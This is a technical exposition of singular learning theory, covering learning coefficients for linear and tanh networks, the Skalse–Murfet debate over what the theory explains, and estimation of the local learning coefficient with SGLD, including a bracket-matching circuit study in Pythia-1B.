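| 50 | 4,687.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Without the hidden layer, the model is a single 100 × 100 matrix. It has half as many weights but can represent exactly the same functions, so any measure that depends only on the class of functions, such as the VC dimension, is the same for both. But the network with a hidden layer has a lower λ whenever the true rank is 98 or less, because many more of its weight settings produce matrices close to low rank. The way a network represents its functions can therefore give it an inductive bias.

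Ferry and colleagues apply this formula to low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large weight matrix by adding a product of two thin ones. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and an update of rank at most 8, half the number of trainable weights is 8,000. If the true update is zero, λ is 3,992, and if it has rank 8, λ is 7,968. These values assume that the model's output responds linearly to the update and that the data can distinguish all the updates that matter. Otherwise, some different updates produce the same outputs on the data, and λ can be lower. The most degenerate of these updates may have a different rank from the true one, and the posterior will then concentrate on them.

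Aoyagi has since found the learning coefficients for linear networks with any number of layers. For example, a chain of ten single linear units multiplies its input by c, the product of ten weights. If the true c is zero, the product rule gives λ = 1/2 and m = 10. The extra layers raise the multiplicity m but leave λ unchanged.

Nonlinear networks are harder. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth units. Suppose a network has one input, one output and H hidden units that apply the function tanh, and the true output is always zero. The network computes

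Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx) = x Σ aᵢbᵢ − (x³/3) Σ aᵢbᵢ³ + (2x⁵/15) Σ aᵢbᵢ⁵ − …

Its output is zero only if all these sums are zero. When the weights bᵢ are small, the sums with higher powers are close to zero anyway, so they restrict the weights less.

Kurumadani explains the resulting bound as a shopping rule. In this case, a shop sells one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the powers in the series for tanh. A customer with a budget of H, the number of input weights, buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last one. λ is at most half the number of items bought. With ten hidden units, the budget of 10 buys the items at 1, 3 and 5, and one seventh of the item at 7. The bound is therefore 11/7, or about 1.57, while half the number of weights is 10. With 1,000 hidden units, the bound is 15.8, while half the number of weights is 1,000.

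With a single input, these bounds agree with exact values Aoyagi found earlier, but they can be too high with more inputs. For the linear network in the table, the bound at true rank 0 is 5,000, but the exact value is 3,750.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a bound by Nagayasu and Watanabe for ReLU networks, which states that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that can represent the true function. If a network with 1,000 parameters is enough, λ is at most 500, even if the trained network has a million parameters and contains the smaller one.

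All these results assume that the network can represent the true function exactly, and the low values of λ come from simple true functions, such as a matrix of low rank or an output of zero. The company doesn't know the true rule for harmful replies and has no reason to think that a small network can represent it. For networks of realistic size, researchers instead estimate λ near a trained solution by sampling.

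### One true distribution and a great deal of data

The VC theorem holds for every distribution D and, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in the class at a stated sample size. Watanabe's theorem is more precise but much narrower. Its λ depends on the true distribution. In the linear network, for example, the same architecture has a different λ for each true rank. The error λ/n is an average over samples, and it is the error of the prediction averaged over the posterior. A single network from the same class, including the one that SGD finds, may do much worse.

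The company's linear filter shows how much these assumptions can help. Suppose the filter outputs a probability of harm by logistic regression, which here is a regular model with three parameters, so λ = 3/2. With 10,000 replies, the expected divergence from the truth is about 0.00015 nats. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the divergence, then implies that the predicted probabilities of harm are off by less than 0.9 percentage points on average. The VC bound on the filter's generalisation gap was 16 percentage points. But the 0.9-point figure assumes that the true probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly, and it ignores terms that vanish only as n grows.

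How large n must be depends on the model. For the chain of ten weights, the leading term of the volume formula predicts that about 10 per cent of all settings have an excess loss below one in a million. The true share is about 84 per cent, because the product of ten numbers below 1 is usually tiny. So even with a million examples, the model is still far from the limit that defines λ, although it has only ten parameters.

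Wang and Yang prove a bound for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess loss over a suitable posterior is at most

(C/n) · (λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀),

where C and C₀ do not depend on n. Unlike the VC bound, its leading term does not grow when redundant parameters leave λ unchanged. One of their applications is to fill in missing entries of a large table, such as 10,000 users' ratings in 20 categories. If the true table has rank 2 and the model allows rank 10, then λ is 10,090, about a fifth of half the number of parameters.

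In this application, however, their limit on C₀ grows as the square of the allowed rank times the number of rows and columns, and contains a logarithm. For the ratings table it is about 13 million, up to a constant factor they do not specify. If that factor were 1, λ ln n would exceed this limit only for n above 10⁵⁰⁰. A guarantee for any real dataset would therefore depend mostly on C₀, though the actual error may be far smaller than the guarantee.

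Like the VC theorem, both results concern new examples from the distribution that produced the data. Levine notes that the theory doesn't ensure that the solution with the smallest λ does what people intended, because a shortcut may fit the training data equally well. In the linear filter, for example, if all replies lie on the diagonal where hostile wording and technical detail rise together, the data determine only the threshold and the sum of the two weights. This lowers λ from 3/2 to 1, but only because the data don't determine how the filter should treat replies off the diagonal.

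## Skalse's polynomial and the dispute over what singular learning theory explains

A low learning coefficient means that many weight settings come close to the best possible loss. It is tempting to conclude that the posterior prefers simple functions, and that this is why neural networks do well on new data. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but argues that this conclusion does not follow from them. His example is a model with 15 parameters,

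f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only data point is x = 1 with the value 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse regards the constant 1 as the best guess because it is the simplest, but claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ. At x⁴ the other four coefficients are zero, so many weights can vary without changing the function, whereas at the constant 1 the last five weights must multiply to 1. A Bayesian learner would therefore favour the more complex function. Skalse expects the same to happen when a polynomial with 500,000 parameters is fitted to 50,000 data points.

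### Checking the example

Skalse does not calculate λ, but we can with the rules from the previous section. Suppose first that the loss is squared error and the inputs take at least five different values, so the data determine all five coefficients. Up to constant factors, K is then the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so we can treat each one separately and add up the results.

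If a coefficient's true value is not zero, the weights that give the right product form a smooth surface, and the coefficient contributes λ = 1/2 with m = 1. If the true value is zero and the coefficient is a product of k weights, it contributes λ = 1/2 with m = k, as in the chain of ten linear units. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 either way, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can represent (as long as the prior is positive around the weights in question), and only the multiplicity m differs.

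| True function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| 0 | 5/2 | 11 |

With the single data point, K is (f(1) − 1)². Changing θ₁ alone changes f(1) at a constant rate, so the weights that fit form a smooth surface with no singular points. They all have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so the five candidates tie. Watanabe's formula also applies only to large n, so it makes no prediction for n = 1.

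Skalse is still right that the model is biased towards x⁴. If all 15 weights are drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, the coefficients fall within 0.1 of those of x⁴ about 17 times as often as they fall within 0.1 of those of the constant 1. Both functions fit the single data point, so learning from that point alone leaves the factor roughly unchanged. For a tolerance of 0.001, the factor is about 120. It grows as a power of a logarithm as the tolerance shrinks, so it appears in m and not in λ.

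A smaller model, f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, shows the effect in λ itself. If the true function is x⁴, K behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶ and λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, λ is 1. So Skalse's example fails as he stated it, but his general claim that a low λ need not go with a simple function is correct.

### What λ is a measure of

In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet granted that some model of this kind must exist, though he was unsure of the coefficients in this one. He replied that λ, the learning coefficient, was never meant to measure a function's complexity in the abstract. Kolmogorov complexity does that, since the length of the shortest program that computes a function does not depend on any particular statistical model. The learning coefficient measures how much information it takes, within one model, to refine weights that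 are already almost right. In some models this takes less information near x⁴ than near a constant, even if people find the constant simpler.

*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) gives an example in which the two notions differ. A universal machine runs a program, and each symbol of the program has some chance of being misread. An ordinary symbol that affects the output adds at most 1/2 to λ. But if the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2), or 1/4 for s = 2. Of two equally long programs that fit the data equally well, the posterior may therefore give more weight to the one that corrects misreadings.

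Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved a relation between the two notions. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a string of data a probability by adding up 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with that string. Troiani and Murfet constructed a single program that imitates a given Bayesian model. It picks a region of the parameter space at random according to the prior, generates a data point from the region's centre, then moves to a smaller region inside it and repeats. The regions shrink fast enough that the program's probability for any dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's. Since this program is one of those in the sum,

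−ln M(data) ≤ F + a constant,

where F is the model's free energy and the constant covers the length of the model's own description. By Watanabe's formula, the main cost of learning the parameters is again λ ln n. But this is only an upper bound, and a different program may describe the same data more briefly. For data from the constant 1, Skalse's polynomial pays (5/2) ln n minus the multiplicity term, while a model with a single adjustable constant pays only (1/2) ln n. A high λ in one model therefore does not prove that the function needs a long program.

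### Which question the theory answers

Skalse's general argument is that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and on its parameter-to-function map, which determines which function each setting of the weights computes. He claims that singular learning theory abstracts away from both, and so cannot explain generalisation.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, found this puzzling because λ depends on both. The polynomial's unusual inductive bias comes from a strange map, which the theory takes into account. He also pointed out that the expected error of λ/n is a result about generalisation, though only for Bayesian prediction.

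Both are right. λ does depend on the map, but the theorems hold for almost any map, good or bad, so they cannot show that neural networks have a good one. Apart from special cases like Jeffreys' prior, the prior adds only a bounded term to the free energy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the theory to reinforcement learning, notes that such terms can still matter a lot when n is small.

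Skalse calls the theory's guarantee a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because the learner does well relative to its own prior. An identity in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes this precise. The free energy equals the total training loss, averaged over the posterior, plus the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. The KL term is small for a solution to which the prior already gave a lot of weight, and the identity holds whether or not the prior suits the problems people care about.

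Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, when older formulas penalise every parameter. He thought the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit and about how SGD relates to Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the datasets people use. He conceded that existing results are far from answering this. The theory reduces the question to why networks have a low λ on such data, and nobody has a good account of what makes data "natural" in this sense. He also accepted that some introductions to the theory had led readers to think it had settled the second question.

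Skalse replied that this described his criticism better than he had himself, and that the two had no technical disagreement. He does not find the first question very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some weight to every computable hypothesis and would have no trouble with surplus parameters. He also thinks that low λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks, but he objects that this is an extra assumption about networks and does not follow from the theorems.

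Another participant tried to supply it with an argument like the one behind Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound. If a small network generates the data, a larger one has spare units, which lower λ. Skalse agreed that someone could probably turn this into a proof, assuming a small network generated the data.

### A map biased towards simple functions

Skalse's own explanation has two parts. The first is that randomly chosen weights compute a function f with probability roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The second is that SGD is about as likely to find a given function as drawing weights at random until they fit the training data. If both hold, SGD is much more likely to find a simple function that fits the data than a complex one.

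Half of the first claim has a short proof. One way to describe f is to describe the map and then specify a set of weights that computes f, which takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits if such weights have probability P(f). No description can be shorter than the shortest one, so

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c covers the description of the map. Complex functions must therefore be rare under any simple map. But this also applies to polynomials that generalise badly, so it can't be what distinguishes neural networks. They would also have to give simple functions nearly as much probability as the bound allows. Skalse's polynomial satisfies the bound too, since a factor of 17 is only about four bits and both functions have short descriptions.

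The evidence that networks do better is mainly experimental. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives conditions under which such a bias may appear, including that the map is nonlinear and much simpler than its typical outputs, and that these outputs don't look pseudorandom. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that the experiments in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its estimated complexity. Changing the random weights so that the networks behaved chaotically weakened the bias and made generalisation worse.

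For the second claim, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021), which Skalse co-wrote, compared how often SGD finds a given function with how often random sampling would, and found that the two probabilities were closely correlated. The paper estimated the sampling probabilities with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. Pakman and colleagues caution that such approximations do not directly apply to networks of practical size.

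If the claims hold, they lead to a bound for finite samples, whereas the formula with λ requires n to go to infinity. Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability p. Drawing random weights until some fit the training data would then take at most about 1/p attempts on average, so the procedure behaves much like choosing from a finite list of 1/p functions. With p = 2^(−1000) and 10,000 examples, the usual bound for a list that contains the true function gives an error of at most about 7 per cent, but nobody knows p for a realistic task.

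### Drawing weights until they fit

The volume hypothesis, which Wilson also favours, is the idea that good solutions take up more volume. If it is right, random sampling should generalise about as well as SGD, which later experiments have tested. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the network fitted up to 32 training examples from two classes, and these networks did worse than ones trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes on larger datasets, and in many models sampling did as well as SGD or better. In one of their examples, however, the advantage of sampling disappeared when the network was wide enough.

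Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied three networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on two datasets of small images. Almost no random setting of the weights fits hundreds of images, so they used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many settings produce each combination from the corrections needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images.

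This supports Skalse's second claim for larger datasets, but 600 images is still very few, and ordinary networks don't have binary weights. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) also found that the answer depends on the network's shape. For products of matrices, with or without nonlinear units, they proved that random sampling generalises worse as the layers get wider and better as the network gets deeper. To their knowledge, the result for wide layers was the first proof that sampling can generalise worse than gradient descent.

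### How much data the limit needs

The other main objection to singular learning theory concerns the limit of infinite data. Classical theory already guarantees that any class of finite VC dimension generalises with enough data, so Skalse thinks that results in this limit don't explain how networks generalise with less.

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that reaching the limit may also take a very large amount of data. In the worst case, the amount needed before the theory's predictions hold grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He admits that worst cases often don't arise in practice. He also objects that the theory needs exact singularities, which a small change to the loss usually removes.

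A one-parameter example shows why this matters. If K = w⁴, λ is 1/4. If K = w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w², λ is 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But it dominates only where K is below about 10⁻¹², so until there are about a trillion examples, the model behaves as if λ were 1/4. Until then, the exact value of 1/2 is misleading, and it is more useful to take the 1/4 from the simpler formula.

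The two scales are far apart in this example, but Vaintrob argues that in real networks they often are not. A two-layer linear network has a low λ only if some singular values of the true matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero. In trained networks, he says, the singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. For α = 0.4, the 100th is 16 per cent of the largest and the 1,000th is 6 per cent. There is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero, and he reports that no choice of cutoff predicts the free energy correctly, even to first order. He left out most of the calculation, so this claim still needs to be checked.

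His other example is a network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). He relies on an analysis in which each hidden unit draws its weights almost independently from one distribution. The free energy then depends on an average over that distribution rather than on the neighbourhood of any singular point. The coefficient that replaces λ need not be rational, whereas a true λ must be.

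Small models can also approach the limit slowly, as the chain of ten weights does. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) makes this point about a toy model with multiplicity 2. For the tiny network with K = a²b², the volume formula in the previous section gives an effective exponent of 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶, while λ is 0.5. The exponent reaches 0.49 only when ε falls to about 10⁻⁴².

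Skalse also questions the assumption that the loss is analytic. With K = a²b², the good settings concentrate where the two axes cross. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and K is at most 10⁻⁸, about 55 per cent of the good settings are in the central square where both weights are below 0.1 in size. With Skalse's loss of min(|a|, |b|), which has sharp corners, the good settings form strips of even width along the axes. Only about 10 per cent of them are in that square, and the crossing does not dominate however much data there is. Comments on *My impression of singular learning theory*, a 2023 forum post, raise a related objection: an analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere, so approximating a network by one may change what happens at the network's singular points.

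Murfet thinks the limit's usefulness is an empirical question. He told Skalse that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small models with little data, but that nobody yet knew whether it would work for large language models. Vaintrob doesn't dispute the experiments either. He thinks they measure real properties of Bayesian learning, such as how the loss varies under the posterior, and that these properties would be informative even if no singularity explained them.

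### What would count as an explanation

Skalse thinks an explanation must identify which functions a network prefers and why those preferences suit real problems. He wants to know, for example, which measure of complexity a given architecture favours, and guesses that for fully connected networks it is close to the size of the smallest logical circuit that computes the function. He expects architecture to matter more than the choice of optimiser, and thinks it could strongly affect how likely a model is to learn goal-directed behaviour. Even a complete answer would assume that the rules people want networks to learn are mostly simple. Pakman and colleagues object on similar grounds to explanations based on volume alone. Whether a set of weights "generalises well" depends on the test data, so saying that such weights fill most of the space comes close to restating what needs explaining.

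Murfet would accept an explanation in terms of λ if someone also showed why λ is low for networks trained on natural data. Both accounts so far mostly concern new inputs from the training distribution. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of shortest programs to derive a bound on the error of Bayesian learning with neural networks that also holds when the distribution changes. Such bounds generally limit the total error over a long sequence, so they allow serious mistakes on the first few unfamiliar inputs.

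According to Levine, a central open question is whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. In his exchange with Skalse, Murfet thought the theory was mainly valuable for explaining phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training, and Skalse agreed that it might be useful for that.

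## Measuring the learning coefficient in a billion-parameter language model

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few kinds of network, so researchers have to estimate it for language models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method that is now standard. It estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is λ computed from only the parameters near one trained solution, w*.

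*Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that this requires choosing how large a neighbourhood to look at. A neighbourhood's coefficient is the smallest coefficient among its best points. For example, when K = w²(w − 1)⁴, a neighbourhood of w = 0 has a coefficient of 1/2 if it excludes w = 1, and 1/4 if it includes w = 1, where K rises only as a fourth power.

### Turning random draws into an estimate

Suppose we draw parameters near w* with a probability density proportional to exp(−tK), so that parameters with a high excess loss K are rare. If the volume of parameters with excess loss at most ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average of K over the draws is λ/t, so multiplying that average by t gives λ. For K = w², the draws are Gaussian with variance 1/(2t), so the average of K is 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2, the correct value of λ.

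Lau and colleagues turn this into a procedure for networks.

1. Choose a trained solution w* and compute its average loss Lₙ(w*) on n examples.
2. Choose an inverse temperature β, a localisation strength γ and a step size η.
3. Starting from w*, take many steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), each of which replaces w by w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. Here ∇L_B is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η for each weight.
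4. Discard the early draws, average the loss over the rest, and compute the estimate nβ · (average loss − Lₙ(w*)).

In each step, the gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them in random directions. If the steps are small enough, the process eventually samples weights w with a density approximately proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2). Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

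The usual β is 1/ln n, so with a million examples nβ is about 72,000. If the average loss of the draws is 0.01 nats above the loss of w*, the estimate is about 720.

### What each setting does and how it can fail

The solution w* has to be close to a local minimum of the loss. Otherwise the sampler moves to points with lower loss, and the estimate is too low by nβ times the gap between the loss at w* and the loss at the minimum. With nβ at 72,000, a gap of 0.001 nats lowers the estimate by about 72, so a true value of 50 would come out as −22. A negative estimate is therefore a clear sign of failure, but a smaller gap can leave the estimate positive and go unnoticed.

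The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. At β = 1 the draws would come from the ordinary posterior, apart from the localisation, and a smaller β spreads them out more. The value 1/ln n comes from Watanabe, who proved that at this temperature the average total loss matches the free energy in its two main terms, nL and λ ln n. Chance variation in the data also shifts the average, but only by an amount that grows as √(ln n).

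The localisation strength γ keeps the draws near w*. If it is too small, the sampler may move into another valley with lower loss. If it is too large, the pull towards w* overwhelms the gradient, and the loss hardly affects where the draws fall. Lau and colleagues conjecture that for suitable γ the method gives the same coefficient as a neighbourhood with a sharp boundary.

In their experience, the step size η matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the weights grow without limit. To detect such errors, they calculate the probability that a related algorithm, which rejects inaccurate steps, would have accepted each step. They recommend an average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps are too large, although their guide mistakenly advises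 increasing the step size in that case.

The sampler also has to run until the average loss stops rising. Even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 per cent of each run in their main tests.

### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn, are the most realistic networks for which the exact λ is available, thanks to Aoyagi's formula. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of them, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The largest had up to 40 hidden layers, each 500 to 3,000 units wide. About half of the matrices had a randomly reduced rank. The estimates closely followed the exact values at every size, both at the weights that generated the data and at weights found by SGD.

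This is good evidence that the method can work with a hundred million parameters. But Lau and colleagues adjusted the sampler separately for each range of sizes, and their advice on settings comes largely from these same networks. They also excluded some runs in which the sampler diverged. The exact formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, but they measured the coefficient at only one solution, so they had to assume that the two values hardly differ.

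For the largest networks in these tests, the sampler took 50,000 steps with a step size of η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the noise could move a weight by only about √(50,000 · 2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.03, while typical weights had a size of about 1. For the smaller networks, the same calculation gives a movement of at most 7 per cent of a typical weight. The tests therefore confirm the method for draws that stay very close to the solution.

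For other networks, Lau and colleagues could only check whether the estimates were consistent. On a small ReLU network, SGLD gave similar estimates to a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset and corrects its numerical errors. They also rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network in a way that doesn't change its function, which in theory should not change the estimate. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only after Lau and colleagues adjusted the sampler by hand to match.

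Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though training loss was near zero in most runs and so didn't reveal these differences. Because the true values are unknown, they recommend comparing estimates only between similar models measured with the same settings.

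### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Researchers have since moved to much larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports uses of the LLC and related susceptibility methods on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a reward model with 9 billion. Susceptibility methods measure how a component responds to a small change in the data. Pythia's developers released checkpoints, or saved copies of the models, from throughout training. Nobody knows the exact λ of such models, and Ji and colleagues point out that nobody had independently established what the measured components do.

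They addressed the second problem using mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers in this field often look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out some computation, by altering or removing parts of the network and observing the effect. This takes separate work for every task and checkpoint. If the LLC agreed with their results, developers could measure every component automatically and see when a new mechanism forms.

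Ji and colleagues chose a task with a known solution. The model reads a string of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ) and predicts the next bracket. Each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A program can keep track of this with a stack, a list of open brackets with the latest on top. Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, learned the task only partly. At positions where the string continued with a closing bracket, its top prediction was correct 59.5 per cent of the time. In most of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which the rules usually also allowed.

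The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLPs process each position separately. Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of the components to a five-stage circuit without using any measurements of geometry. These components encode the bracket, update the stack, read which type of bracket has to close, convert this into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. Deleting the part of their activity that records the stack lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while deleting random parts of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

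They measured the geometry by changing the weights of one component at a time. They used the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the changed model's predictions as the loss K. K is zero at the checkpoint and can't be lower anywhere else, so the estimate can't be negative. The estimate measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its weights, whether or not those predictions are correct.

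### From a sum of curvatures to a count of directions

Near the checkpoint, K is approximately quadratic. If the weights move a distance u in one of the main directions, K rises by μu²/2, where the curvature μ is an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. Write τ for nβ, and r for 1/√γ, the width of the Gaussian that keeps the draws near the checkpoint. The draws then have density proportional to

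exp(−τμu²/2 − u²/(2r²)),

which is a Gaussian with variance r²/(1 + τr²μ). Averaging μu²/2 and multiplying by τ gives this direction's contribution to the estimate,

½ · s/(1 + s), with s = τr²μ.

| s | Contribution to the estimate | s/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00495 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

When s is small, a direction contributes almost s/2. If this holds for every direction, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, the sum of all the curvatures. When s is large, a direction contributes about 1/2 however steep it is. If this holds for every direction, the estimate is about half the number of directions, which is the value of λ for an exactly quadratic loss.

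The result depends heavily on the settings. Suppose a component has 10 steep directions with s = 9 and 1,000 shallow ones with s = 0.01. The steep directions contribute 4.5 in total and the shallow ones 4.95. Making τ a hundred times larger raises the steep directions' contribution only to 4.99, but raises the shallow directions' contribution to 250.

The formula is also a reason to be cautious about low estimates. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of about 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million parameters trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, using γ = 100. If the loss was quadratic and β had its usual value, any direction with a curvature below about 0.018 contributed less than 1/4 to the estimate. The true λ could therefore be much higher than 1,000.

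### How far sampling moves the weights

Ji and colleagues first applied SGLD to every component at every checkpoint, with very weak localisation. In a selection of runs that they examined, the weights had typically moved by almost five times their own size after 160 steps. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to an average of 10.56 during sampling, close to the 10.83 expected from guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens. Without the gradient, the loss was 11.59, so noise accounted for most of the increase.

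They then tried the standard settings of a popular software library, including γ = 100. The weights still moved by three to seven times their size, and no run ended with the model's predictions intact. A rough calculation explains the large movement, since γ = 100 on its own allows each weight to vary by about 1/√100 = 0.1, while a typical weight in Pythia-1B has a size of about 0.024. With the smaller of two step sizes, at least 21 of 24 estimates were negative, because the sampler had found weights that did better on the test strings than the original model.

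Much stronger localisation, with γ = 10⁶, kept the movement to about 8 per cent of a typical weight and preserved the predictions. But the gradient then had almost no effect, so the draws followed the Gaussian around the checkpoint. With nβ at its standard value of 636, a direction would need a curvature of about 1,570 for s to reach 1.

These tests were harder for the method than its usual applications, because Pythia-1B was trained to predict ordinary text and its weights were not at a minimum of the bracket loss. The negative estimates are the failure that Lau and colleagues warn of. The library's settings might work better with the loss on which a model was trained. Even so, every weight moved by several times its size, compared with a few per cent in the tests on linear networks, so those tests do not support estimates made in this way.

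Such estimates can also look meaningful when they mostly reflect the training loss. If sampling always damages the model until its average loss reaches about the same level, the excess over the original loss grows as the model improves. For the whole model, the weakly localised estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the original loss across the 154 checkpoints. From step 2,000 on, a constant loss after sampling explained much less of the variation, so it cannot fully explain the later estimates.

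To avoid these problems, Ji and colleagues accepted only draws that barely changed the model's predictions. The KL divergence could be at most 0.02 nats and accuracy could change by at most 2 percentage points, with similar limits on the loss and the weights. When τ was too large for draws to meet these limits, they computed the spectrum of curvatures directly and used the formula.

### Fisher information and the effect of removing a component

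The researchers measured each component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates for the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with these effects and 0.997 with the Fisher trace. At the τ used, the estimate was practically a rescaled Fisher trace.

Ji and colleagues then compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints. For each component, they calculated the partial rank correlation between changes in its Fisher trace and changes in its causal effect. This statistic measures how closely two rankings agree after removing what other variables can explain, here the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97 per cent of components had a positive one. They got a similar result when they retested 33 components on new strings.

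Most of this agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared. Each component's Fisher trace still had a correlation of 0.50 with the median causal effect of all components, and 0.26 with the effect of another component chosen at random. The association was almost as strong outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56). A developer who saw a component's Fisher trace change would learn that something in the model was changing, but not much about which component had acquired a new role.

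One reason is that a component's Fisher trace also depends on other components, which determine its input and what later layers do with its output. When Ji and colleagues divided the changes among these causes, the component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth.

A simpler measurement was much more specific. If we multiply a component's output by 1 + g, the curvature of K with respect to g measures how sensitive the predictions are to the strength of that output. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's causal effect, and after controlling for it, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with them. The close match is not very surprising, since removing a component means setting g to −1, and the curvature describes the same intervention for small g. But measuring the curvature requires no sampling and only one number per component.

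The count of steep directions at a large τ was also more specific to each component than the Fisher trace. It tracked causal changes at 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it. According to Ji and colleagues, the circuit components became more important by growing stronger along directions that were already steep. If s rises from 9 to 90 in one such direction, its contribution to the Fisher trace grows tenfold, but its contribution to the count rises only from 0.45 to 0.49.

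### What the LLC adds to Fisher information

In theory, the LLC contains information that the Fisher matrix at a single point does not. At the centre of the cross in the tiny network with K = a²b², every entry of the Fisher matrix is zero, but λ is 1/2. Ji and colleagues prove that the LLC adds no information when the map from weights to predictions has the same rank throughout a neighbourhood of the solution. The Fisher matrix at the solution then has that rank too, and the LLC is exactly half of it.

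Pythia-1B showed almost no sign of the difference. For small changes to a component's weights, the average loss agreed with its quadratic approximation to within 0.04 per cent. At τr² = 10⁴, the correction for higher powers typically made up 0.03 per cent of the LLC estimate. Within the region where predictions stay the same, the curvatures are enough to calculate the estimate without sampling.

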